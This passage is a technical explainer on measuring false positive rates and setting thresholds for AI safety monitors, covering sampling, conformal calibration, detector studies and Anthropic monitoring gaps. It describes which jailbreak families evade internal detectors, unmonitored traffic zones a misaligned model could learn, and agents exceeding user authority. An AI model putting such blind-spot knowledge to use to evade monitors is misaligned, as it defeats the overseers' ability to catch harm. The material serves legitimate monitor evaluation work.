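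Judging whether an agent exceeded its authority is harder than judging whether it completed its task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) scores the two separately. In a validation sample, human labels matched the automated judge's on every question about task completion and on 97% of questions about exceeding authority. A 3% disagreement rate is small for a benchmark but far too large for confirming a false positive rate of 0.05%.

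Downstream outcomes, such as approvals and complaints, are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic warns that people who see many of them stop paying close attention, so an approval is weak evidence that an action was benign. A denial is probably more informative, and Anthropic drew its 52 real over-eager actions from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. Judging a prompt by whether its output is harmful is not simple either. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 outputs that the automated grader HarmBench had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

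Some disagreement comes from how the labelling task is set up. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists exchanges on which annotators split almost evenly, including one that begins with a question about the price of bribing a high-school referee. One reason for such splits is that an unsafe question can have a safe answer, so annotators need to know whether they are judging the question or the whole exchange.

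For agents, *MobileGrail* (2026) has the annotator write down what the user authorised before looking at the run, which should stop the agent's choices from influencing the standard. It keeps the label "safe" for certain ambiguous actions but tolerates a monitor that flags them.

### What a few mislabelled cases do to the FPR

If a share c of a supposedly benign sample is harmful, then

measured FPR = (1 − c) × true FPR + c × TPR

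Suppose a monitor has a true FPR of 0.05% and a TPR of 90%, and the operator tests it on a million cases labeled benign, of which 0.1% are actually harmful. The monitor flags about 500 of the 999,000 benign cases and 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The operator counts all 1,400 as false alarms and reports an FPR of 0.14%, almost three times the true rate.

The problem gets worse if the operator uses the same sample to set the threshold. A budget of 0.05% allows 500 alarms, so the operator raises the threshold until only 500 remain. Even if all 500 were harmful cases, the monitor would catch only 500 of the 1,000. If these cases are representative of harmful traffic, one wrong label in a thousand has lowered the TPR from 90% to at most 50%.

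Contamination matters little when its rate is far below the FPR. If only 1 case in 100,000 were harmful, as in the earlier chatbot example, the measured rate would be 0.051%. In a set as contaminated as Zhou and colleagues' sample of OR-Bench, harmful prompts would account for most of the flags. A monitor that flagged 5% of the true hard negatives and 90% of the harmful prompts would appear to have an FPR of 37%.

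The operator can fix this by checking only the 1,400 flagged cases instead of relabeling all million. Removing the 900 that are harmful brings the estimate back to 0.05%, and the 100 harmful cases that the monitor missed barely affect it. But reviewers who know that the monitor flagged a case may be inclined to label it harmful, which would make the FPR look too low. It is safer to mix in some unflagged cases and hide the monitor's scores from reviewers.

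### A specification for one coding assistant

Imagine an assistant that edits code, runs commands and reads web pages for the staff of a software company. A monitor checks each action before the assistant takes it. The company's definition of "benign" might borrow its trust boundary, block rules and exceptions from auto mode:

1. A case is one proposed action, together with everything the user has written in the session.
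2. An action is benign if the user asked for it, or if the request clearly requires it, and its effects stay within the project folder and the test database.
3. Installing packages that the project already lists and pushing to the session's own branch are also benign.
4. Deleting work that the agent did not create, using credentials it found by searching, skipping a safety check and sending code to an outside service are not benign unless the user named that specific action. Approval of a similar action earlier is not enough.
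5. Security testing of the company's own code is benign. Attacking anyone else's systems is not, whatever reason the user gives.
6. Instructions in files and web pages are benign if following them serves the user's request, but they never authorise an action that the user did not.
7. Rarity and failure do not make an action harmful. Success, frequency and a click on "approve" do not make it benign.
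8. Two engineers label each case without seeing the monitor's score, and write down what the user authorised before they look at the action. If they cannot agree, they mark it "unclear", and the company reports the FPR both with and without the unclear cases.
9. Randomly sampled actions go into the ordinary set and deliberately chosen lookalikes into the hard-negative set. The company never combines the two into one FPR.

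## Collecting a sample of ordinary traffic

Once the operator has defined benign use, they need to collect and label enough cases to measure an FPR that may be far below 1%. The product's own traffic is the best source. Operators of new products don't have any yet, and outside researchers can rarely get it, so both tend to rely on text that somebody else collected or made up.

### Where the cases come from

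A random sample of a product's logs reflects its real mix of users and can be as recent as the operator likes, but it has no labels. It also leaves out customers whose contracts forbid storing their text. A monitor that already blocks requests also distorts the logs, because a biologist who was blocked twice last month may have stopped asking. The remaining biology questions will look tamer than the ones biologists would like to send.

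Operators usually remove names, addresses and account numbers before anyone reads the sample. A prompt full of placeholders may get a different score from the original, so it is safer to score each case before removing anything and to store the score with the cleaned text.

In a shadow deployment, a candidate monitor runs on live traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them, as Anthropic has done with misuse classifiers. This covers the same people as the logs, and the operator can keep the scores without keeping the text. Until someone labels the flags, the flag rate is only an upper bound on the FPR. A shadow deployment also can't show how users and agents respond to being blocked. Users rephrase, and an agent may retry a blocked command several times, with another chance of a false alarm at each attempt.

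Researchers without access to live traffic mostly use public datasets. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) and *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contain messages from real users. Dolly, from Databricks, and Alpaca, from Stanford, are curated sets of instructions for training chatbots.

| Dataset | Contents | Collected | Source of the harm labels |
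|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | About 1 million conversations with a free ChatGPT service, whose users agreed to share them | April 2023 to May 2024 | Two automatic classifiers |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations with 25 models, from a demo and a site for comparing models | April to August 2023 | OpenAI's moderation classifier |
| ToxicChat | About 10,000 English prompts to a demo of the model Vicuna | Spring 2023 | Researchers, with automatic labels for prompts that looked clearly safe |
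| Dolly | About 15,000 instructions and answers by Databricks employees | Spring 2023 | None |
| Alpaca | 52,000 instructions that an OpenAI model generated from 175 handwritten examples | Early 2023 | None |

Free demos attract an unrepresentative group of users. Zheng and colleagues thought that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. WildChat's two classifiers flagged about 10% of user messages between them, which would be a very high rate for an office assistant. The data mostly lacks paying businesses and the long documents they work on. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) also warns that public datasets skew towards casual use.

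All five are also old, though WildChat now has a larger version that runs into 2025. The other four date from the first months after ChatGPT became popular. None of the five contains an agent's tool calls, so they can't help test a monitor for the coding assistant described above.

WildChat's labels come from two classifiers, and keeping only the messages they didn't flag would probably make the false positive rate look too low, just as cleaning a sample with an overcautious model judge does. ToxicChat has better labels because people made many of them, but it is a hundred times smaller than WildChat.

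Dolly and Alpaca are useful for checking that a detector works at all, but their prompts are tidy. An employee asked for a summarising task has no reason to paste in part of a log file or swear at the model. Tehabsim and colleagues treated Dolly as curated text and the two chat datasets as stand-ins for deployment, and thresholds they set on Dolly often failed to hold on real users' prompts. Dolly may also be too similar to the data a detector was built with. One detector they tested uses 300 Dolly prompts and 300 Alpaca prompts as examples of benign text. They excluded those Dolly prompts from calibration and testing, but the remaining ones come from the same employees doing the same exercise.

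An operator can also have a language model write synthetic conversations. This is sometimes the only option before launch, and it can supply cases from groups that hardly appear in the logs, such as Welsh-speaking pharmacists. The text is as recent as the model that wrote it, but it imitates users' habits rather than recording them. The conversations are labeled harmless because the model was instructed to write something harmless, and the errors in OR-Bench show how unreliable such labels can be. It seems reasonable to use synthetic cases to look for weak spots, but a mistake to include them in an estimate of the FPR.

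### What to count and how to draw it

A monitor's false positive rate depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a monitor checks every tool call and wrongly flags 0.05% of benign ones. If runs average 49 calls, as the security-testing runs in *ScopeJudge* did, and errors are independent, about 2.4% of benign runs will contain a false alarm. The natural unit for setting the threshold is whatever the monitor classifies, such as a message, a whole conversation or a single action. Converting the result to a rate per run or per account then gives a better idea of what users will experience.

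The sampling unit also determines whose behaviour the sample includes. A random sample of messages comes mostly from heavy users, whereas a random sample of accounts may come mostly from people who tried the product once. An operator should sample messages to estimate the number of alarms per day. Sampling accounts is better for estimating the share of users who will ever trigger an alarm, provided the operator reviews everything each account did.

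A simple random draw gives every case the same chance of being picked, so it includes few cases from small groups. In a stratified draw, the operator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and takes a chosen number of cases from each. Languages and long inputs are easy to identify automatically. Professions are harder, and the operator may have to guess them from the topic or the type of account. Wrong guesses don't bias the overall estimate, as long as the operator records which group each case was drawn from and how likely it was to be picked.

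Here is an invented sample of 40,000 benign requests that deliberately includes too many from two small groups:

| Group | Share of benign traffic | Cases drawn | Flags | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests in English | 95% | 20,000 | 4 | 0.02% |
| Other languages | 4% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Security work | 1% | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

Dividing all 224 flags by 40,000 gives an FPR of 0.56%, which is badly wrong because half the sample comes from 5% of the traffic. To correct this, the operator multiplies each group's FPR by its share of the traffic and adds up the results:

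0.95 × 0.02% + 0.04 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.047%

Oversampling hardly improves this overall figure. Its margin of error is about 41% either way, compared with 45% for a simple random draw of the same size, because the estimate still depends heavily on the four flags in the largest group. Oversampling mainly improves the estimates for small groups. A simple random draw would include about 400 security requests, with about eight flags among them, too few to distinguish an FPR of 1% from one of 3%. Oversampling yields 200 flags for security work, which reduces the margin of error to about 14% either way.

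Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude for signs of misbehaving agents, and it samples different kinds of traffic at different rates. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of these rates in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For most staff, one monitor checks all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. Another checks 25% of exchanges from common coding agents in which a tool call might have a significant effect. Monitoring also covers 0.2% of other internal API traffic with signs of tool use, and an additional 0.02% of all traffic.

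This allocation makes sense for finding dangerous actions, but it is less suited to estimating an FPR. A case sampled at 25% represents four cases, while one sampled at 0.02% represents 5,000, so a single false alarm at the lowest rate would add 5,000 to the estimated number of false alarms. Anthropic also describes the 0.02% coverage as inconsistent, so 5,000 may not be the right weight.

This monitoring excludes some non-coding use. Mowshowitz objects to any zone that is never checked, since a misaligned model could learn where it is. He would give every output a small random chance of review. This would also help measure false alarms, because reweighting can correct for a low chance of selection but not for a chance of zero.

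### How many cases are enough

Suppose a monitor raises no flags on n independent benign cases. If its true FPR were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, often called the rule of three. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no flags.

A monitor with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing that test, which requires no flags in 3,000 cases. To avoid rejecting a good monitor, an operator needs to use a larger sample and allow some flags. With 19,500 cases and up to 12 flags allowed, the upper bound is still just below 0.1%, and the same monitor would pass about 80% of the time.

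Measuring the FPR takes far more data than bounding it. When flags are rare, the margin of error depends almost entirely on how many the operator sees. For a 95% margin of a fifth either way, the expected number is (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, so the sample size is

n ≈ 96 / FPR

| FPR | Cases without a flag to show it is lower | Cases to estimate it to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 9,500 |
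| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 192,000 |
| 0.0009% | 330,000 | 10.7 million |

If harm is rare, people need to check only the flagged cases rather than label all 192,000. About 96 of the flags will be false alarms, and reviewing those at five minutes each will take eight hours.

Published tests are often much smaller. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on 200 Dolly prompts, so a threshold set for a 1% FPR depends on the two or three highest scores. They measured the FPR on 500 prompts from each chat dataset. If five of the 500 were flagged, the measured FPR would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. A sample of that size can reveal a threshold that far exceeds the 1% target but is too small to confirm that a threshold meets it. For Claude Code's auto mode, 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls is about 40 false alarms, so the true rate is between roughly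 0.3% and 0.5%.

All of these figures assume that the cases are independent, and messages from the same person usually aren't. Someone who writes crime novels may set off the monitor in every chapter. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's cases. With 50 messages per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. A sample of 192,000 messages is then worth only about 32,500 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from a fifth to almost a half. Taking fewer messages from more people is the obvious remedy. For agents, the operator should take a few actions from each of many runs, because one run can repeat a harmless but suspicious command dozens of times.

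Random samples are much better for measuring benign traffic than for finding harm. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. That is at most about 1,300 election conversations and five violations. With so few violations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005% because of chance alone. Labelling errors matter even more, since wrongly marking 1 conversation in 50,000 as a violation would be enough to produce all five.

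The 1,300 or so election conversations would be a decent start on a benign sample for an election monitor. If the monitor flagged none of the permitted ones, its false positive rate on them would probably be below about 0.24%. But Anthropic expected the share of political questions to rise as Election Day approached, so a sample from one week may soon have the wrong proportions.

### What privacy leaves visible

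The operator may be allowed to process a message but not to keep it. Retention rules can require deletion after a set period, perhaps before a complaint reveals that an alarm was false. Some business contracts forbid the developer from storing prompts at all. A monitor can still score such traffic as it passes through and count the flags, but nobody can read the flagged cases afterwards. The operator then can't tell how many flags are false unless customers review some themselves.

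These customers may well be unusual. A hospital or a bank is more likely than a hobbyist to insist on such a contract, and its staff ask different questions. Leaving them out of the sample and assuming they resemble everyone else seems risky, particularly for a monitor that looks for biology or fraud.

Automated summaries can recover some of the lost information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for producing them. A Claude model first reads each conversation and records features such as its topic, leaving out personal details. Software converts these records into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, and groups the records whose embeddings are close. Claude then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and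 Claude removes summaries that might identify someone. Analysts can browse the remaining summaries without opening the conversations.

Clio identified the right topic for 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is encouraging for broad questions about usage, but real conversations change subject more often than synthetic ones, and identifying a topic is easier than deciding whether a request is permitted. A 6% error rate would also be far too high for confirming a false positive rate of 0.05%.

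A tool like Clio is more useful for suggesting which kinds of harmless traffic to test. Anthropic used it to find groups of harmless conversations that its safety classifiers had been flagging, including job seekers asking about their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players working out combat statistics. Few people would think to include either in a set of hard negatives. The operator can then write or collect examples of each kind and measure how often the monitor flags them.

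Clio's summaries omit individual wording by design, so they can't be used to calibrate a threshold. Clio also leaves out rare uses, because small groups are the easiest to trace to a person, but a small group of specialists may account for a large share of the false alarms. Lowering the minimum group size would reveal more of these groups but give their members less privacy, and better clustering would not remove that trade-off.

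In the pilot described in its August 2026 post, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of Claude usage with Anthropic Insights, another privacy-preserving tool. Anthropic collected the data and the researchers analysed the aggregate results. This lets outsiders study their own questions about current users, but they can't run their own monitor on the conversations or relabel a doubtful case.

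### Traffic that the monitor never saw

A sample can also be wrong because the monitor was off for part of the traffic. Anthropic disclosed such a case in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the figures. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags.

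These 133 million exchanges would have looked benign in a log of flags, because no working classifier was checking them. Applying the rule of three to the zero recorded flags would give an absurdly low false positive rate, below about 2 in 100 million. Every logged case therefore needs a field that records whether the monitor ran and which version it was. The operator should leave out cases where it didn't run rather than count them as passes.

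Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human turn from the period for harmful biology, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms and 378 came from authorised red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the weakness. Together, these two groups made up about 95% of the flags. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. According to The Next Web, they found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

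This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but the category of authorised testing deserves some suspicion. Reading 30 of 378 transcripts and finding no problems is compatible with about 35 of the 378 having one. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. A red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous things, so an attacker in that job would have looked like the other red-teamers. Reading only flagged transcripts also can't show what the scan missed. To find that out, somebody would have to read a random sample of the unflagged ones, and finding no problems in 3,000 would only put the rate of missed cases below 0.1%.

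Anyone assembling a benign sample should be wary of the high proportion of testing. Contractors and red-teamers send requests that customers seldom send, so their traffic should form a separate stratum even when all of it is permitted. If it ends up in the ordinary set, the operator will raise the threshold to avoid flagging people who are trying to trigger the monitor, and the monitor will miss more real attacks.

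The gap lasted so long partly because nobody had listed these platforms as places to check. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not include them as a source of risk, and the company now thinks other such gaps are more likely.

Anthropic had already made a similar mistake in a search for incidents that occurred during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents in July 2026. The AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing transcripts for the evaluation group METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

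A larger random sample would not have helped in either case, because the missing traffic had no chance of being drawn. The operator has to start from a list of every route by which requests reach the model, including staff tools, contractors and test systems, and compare the volume on each route with the number of scores in the monitor's log. The operator can easily find routes missing from the log by sending a harmless test request down each one and checking that its score arrives.

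## Setting the alarm threshold and testing it on real users

Once the benign sample has labels, the operator can use it to set the threshold. With 200 calibration cases and a 5% false-alarm budget, the simple quantile rule sets the threshold so that ten scores exceed it. On average, about 5.5% of new benign cases will exceed it, because the threshold fits the sample slightly better than the traffic it came from. A small correction brings the expected rate within 5%, but only for traffic that resembles the calibration set.

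### A threshold with a guarantee

The correction comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods whose guarantees hold for small samples as well as large ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a version for detecting outliers. The operator sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position

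k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the budget and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 200 cases and a 5% budget, 201 × 0.95 is 190.95, so the threshold is the 191st smallest score and nine calibration cases score above it.

This works because a new benign case from the same source as the 200 calibration cases is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when all the scores are ranked together. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 10 in 201 chance, just under 5%. This holds for any detector, however its scores are distributed.

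The formula also gives a minimum sample size. For a 0.1% budget, the operator needs at least 999 cases, because with 998, k is 999 and there is no 999th score. With exactly 999 cases, the threshold is the highest score. The 0.0009% FPR in the chatbot example would require about 111,000 cases.

One set of calibration scores can serve several budgets. *ConformalGuard* ranks each incoming email against 2,000 legitimate ones. Emails that score in the top 10% go to an analyst, and those in the top 1% go to a specialist. The system blocks anything in the top 0.5%, so the most disruptive response has the smallest budget.

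The rule assumes only that new benign cases are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases together is equally likely. A random sample of last week's traffic roughly meets this assumption if this week's users behave the same way. The earlier sample of 40,000 requests violates it because half of its cases come from 5% of the traffic. Using that sample without weights would set the threshold far too high, so the operator has to weight the groups or calibrate on a simple random sample.

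The detector must also stay fixed. If the operator trains it on the calibration cases, those cases will tend to score lower than new ones. After any change to the model or its prompt, the operator must rescore the calibration set, preferably with fresh cases. Even then, the guarantee covers benign traffic as a whole, not each group of users.

Harmful cases in the calibration set reduce detections, as in the earlier example of mislabelled cases, but they don't necessarily break the FPR guarantee. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that the FPR stays within budget as long as the fraction of these harmful cases that score above the threshold is larger than the budget.

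### One calibration set can be unlucky

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the true FPR varies from one set to another. For detectors without tied scores, this rate follows a beta distribution that depends only on the sample size and the budget. With 200 cases and a 5% budget, about 45% of calibration sets give a true FPR above 5%, and one in twenty gives a true FPR above 7.7%. Smaller budgets need much larger samples. Even with 1,600 cases, a 1% budget has about a 3% chance of producing a true FPR above 1.5%.

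An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying within the 5% budget can leave at most four of the 200 scores above the threshold, instead of nine. The average FPR then drops to about 2.5%, half the budget, and the monitor loses some detections. With 2,000 calibration cases, the average FPR at the same confidence would be about 4.2%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* suggests this stricter control when a single violation is costly and the calibration set is large enough.

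### Thresholds from tidy prompts fail on real ones

Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when calibration prompts don't resemble real traffic. They used four detectors that read a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with stored examples.
- GradSafe compares gradients, the signals that would adjust the model's parameters in training, with those of safe and unsafe prompts.
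- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- The linear probe is a simple classifier of internal activations.

For comparison they added a baseline based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a piece of text.

They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The twelve families of attacks included translations into Zulu, harmful requests split into parts, persuasive rewordings, and prompts that end in an optimised string of characters.

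The researchers set thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 Dolly prompts. MTK's false positive rate for Llama-2 stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, and MTK caught 92.9% of one attack family, compared with the 95% its developers had reported. MTK flagged 11.6% of 500 ToxicChat prompts for Llama-3, 23.6% for Llama-2, 25.2% for Vicuna and 27.2% for Mistral. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs had false positive rates above 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of WildChat prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

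Some of the smaller excesses could be due to chance. The researchers calculated that a calibration set of 200 could plausibly produce an FPR of up to about 9% this way, and HiddenDetect stayed below that on most models. But most of the pairs were above 9%, even after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Calibrating MTK on equally small sets of ToxicChat prompts still gave a lower FPR than calibrating it on Dolly, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little, so stray attacks in the benign data don't explain it either. Thresholds transferred imperfectly between ToxicChat and WildChat, but better than Dolly's thresholds transferred to either.

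This is partly because MTK and the probe use other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, so Dolly prompts get low scores. But the perplexity baseline doesn't use examples, and it still flagged between 12.2% and 17.4% of ToxicChat prompts. Real prompts seem to be more unusual than Dolly prompts in ways that several kinds of detector pick up. The problem also appears in ordinary email, though it is milder. When *ConformalGuard* calibrated a classifier for a 1% FPR on legitimate emails from one collection, the classifier flagged 2.1% of those from another.

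### What recalibrating costs

Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought the FPR back to around 5%, but the detectors then missed many more attacks. These are the results for Llama-2, with each TPR averaged over the twelve families and each FPR measured on ToxicChat:

| Detector | FPR, 5% threshold from Dolly | TPR | FPR, 5% threshold from ToxicChat | TPR | TPR with a 1% budget | Mean AUROC |
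|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 12.5% | 0.935 |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% | 22.0% | 0.937 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% | 7.9% | 0.893 |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.950 |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% | 17.1% | 0.574 |

With thresholds from ToxicChat, MTK catches fewer attacks than GradSafe. It looks far better than GradSafe with thresholds from Dolly, but that is because it flags three times as many real users. An operator who relied on the Dolly results could easily choose the worse detector.

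With the false positive rate capped at 1%, no internal detector averaged a true positive rate above 41.6% on any of the four models. That cap is still loose, since a 1% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms a day in the chatbot example.

### How a high AUROC hides missed attacks

MTK on Llama-3 had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks at a 1% budget. The linear probe had a lower AUROC, 0.938, but caught 41.6%. Choosing the method with the higher AUROC would have caught fewer than half as many attacks.

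AUROC is the average TPR over every possible FPR from 0 to 100%. The range from 0 to 1% is a hundredth of that, so it can contribute at most 0.01. A detector could catch nothing at a 1% FPR and still have an AUROC of 0.99. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found something close to this for models that take images as well as text, where most of the existing detectors it tested had a very low TPR at a 1% FPR, often close to zero.

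In the earlier example, MTK's detection rate on Llama-2 jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attacks came from a family called SAA, whose prompts combine a fixed template with an optimised suffix, and their scores were closely bunched. If all the attacks had exactly the same score, and 5.8% of benign prompts scored higher, the AUROC would be 0.942, the same as MTK's. The TPR would be zero at any FPR below 5.8% and 100% at any FPR above it. If benign and attack scores had instead followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, MTK would have caught about 73% of the attacks at an FPR of 5.4%.

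On a test set of 500 benign prompts, the difference between 5.4% and 7.6% is 11 prompts. A slightly different group of users could therefore shift the threshold enough to change the detector from missing most of these attacks to catching them all, or the reverse. An operator who accepts the extra false alarms and picks the lower threshold after seeing which attacks it catches no longer has the conformal guarantee, and should measure the FPR again on fresh benign prompts.

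Scores did not always bunch so close to the threshold. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of the attacks, and small changes to the threshold would not have helped. The suffix seems to hide these attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts with different harmful requests, and on Llama-3 MTK caught 0.7% of them with the suffixes and 96.9% without.

Other attacks showed the same problem as SAA. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20%. Without SAA, nine pairings still did, mostly because of the Zulu translations.

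The perplexity baseline had a mean AUROC below 0.6 on every model, yet it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four, even at a 1% false-positive budget. It could be a useful second detector. But if an alarm from either detector counts, the two have to share the budget, so each would need a higher threshold than it would alone.

### Changing the reference set moves the blind spots

MTK's score depends on its reference set of 1,600 prompts, half benign and half malicious. When the researchers redrew this set at random and kept the test prompts the same, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100%.

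They then replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts built like SAA attacks, refitted the detector and recalibrated it to 5%. The figures are averages over three reference sets:

| Model | SAA caught, original set | SAA caught, new set | Other eleven families, original set | Other eleven families, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
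| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Swapping in ordinary malicious prompts didn't raise detection of SAA on any of the models, so the gains came from the SAA-like examples. On three models, those examples fixed a known blind spot but lowered scores on everything else by several points. On Mistral, they made SAA detection worse and ruined performance on everything else. An operator who adds examples of the latest attack to a reference set should therefore retest all the old attacks too.

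A few malformed prompts in the reference set can also affect the results. The set for Llama-2 contained three, and across 50 random draws the AUROC for SAA tended to rise with the number of malformed prompts in the set. They affected the ranking more than detection at the 5% threshold.

MTK's published results use one random seed per model, which determines the reference set, among other things. When the researchers tried about 50 seeds, the published one had the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone probably chose the seeds for their results, and a typical reference set would probably do worse.

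The study has several limits. The four models are old and small, and larger models may represent harmful intent more clearly. The researchers had to adapt GradSafe themselves for the models other than Llama-2, so it might perform better on those models than the results show. The attackers used published prompts and didn't try to evade the detectors, so the TPRs are probably too high. The TPR also counts flagged attack prompts even if the model would not have given a harmful answer.

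WildChat's automatic labels are another weakness, because any harmful prompts they missed would inflate the FPR. But people labelled much of ToxicChat, and the FPRs there were about as high. Dolly is probably a poor basis for calibration, but it is much less certain how far a good modern detector's FPR would drift.

### When no threshold meets the budget

A monitor may be unable to reach a small FPR. Many monitors are language models that rate suspicion on a short scale, and many benign cases can get the top score. If 15% of benign cases do, any threshold that flags the top score has an FPR of at least 15%, and any higher threshold raises no alarms. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum the saturation floor.

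Their monitors rated each message from 1 to 10, and each agent run was assigned the highest rating of any message in it. The monitor mentioned earlier, which had a floor of 63% in the prompt-injection test, read the conversation so far and rated how malicious the tasks in it were. Every run in this test contained an injected instruction, and a run counted as benign if the agent ignored it. The monitor was rating the instruction rather than the agent's response to it.

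When the researchers gave the same model the same conversation but asked it to rate only the agent's latest action, its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.985, and it caught 99.7% of the attacks within a 10% budget. But when they tried three main monitors on two kinds of attack, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold at a 2% budget.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still have a high floor on its false positive rate. In the test where a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but gave its top score to 13% of benign runs. A similar problem occurs when the false positive rate changes sharply between neighbouring thresholds. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of benign runs and a threshold of 10 flagged none. To flag no more than 10% of benign runs, the operator would have to use 10 and would catch only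 55% of the harmful runs.

The conformal rule can only choose among the scores a model produces, so when there are few distinct scores, its threshold can be stricter than the budget requires. In *ConformalGuard*, GPT-4o gave only ten distinct values when asked for the probability that an email was phishing. The best threshold within a 1% budget had an FPR of 0.1% and caught 56.4% of unwanted emails, while the next lower threshold caught 88.7% but had an FPR of 1.5%. Averaging three runs with some randomness in the answers produced 105 distinct values and raised the TPR to 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%, but took three times as much computation.

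Breaking ties at random did better still, with a TPR of 80.0% at an FPR of about 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, which would be hard to explain to someone whose email the system had blocked. An easier option is to use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe", as Pramod and colleagues did with two safety classifiers. In the split-task test, those classifiers gave few benign runs a top score.

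Counting the distinct scores is also a good way to find bugs. When one monitor used up its output limit on reasoning before giving a rating, the software recorded the lowest score. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, which is no better than guessing.

### What to report

A report on a monitor should let a reader estimate how many of their own users it would flag and which attacks it would miss. MTK on Llama-2, with its threshold from ToxicChat, serves as an example:

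1. Name the source of the benign cases, when they were collected and who labelled them. MTK's came from a public demo in spring 2023, with about 1,000 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing.
2. State the budget and the unit it applies to, such as a message, an action or a whole run. Here it was 5% of prompts.
3. Give the realised FPR with an interval, measured on cases that played no part in setting the threshold. MTK flagged 27 of 500 prompts, or 5.4%, so the true rate is probably between 3.7% and 7.7%. The target alone isn't enough. When Pramod and colleagues aimed for 10% using 58 benign runs, the realised rates ranged from 1.3% to 13.0%.
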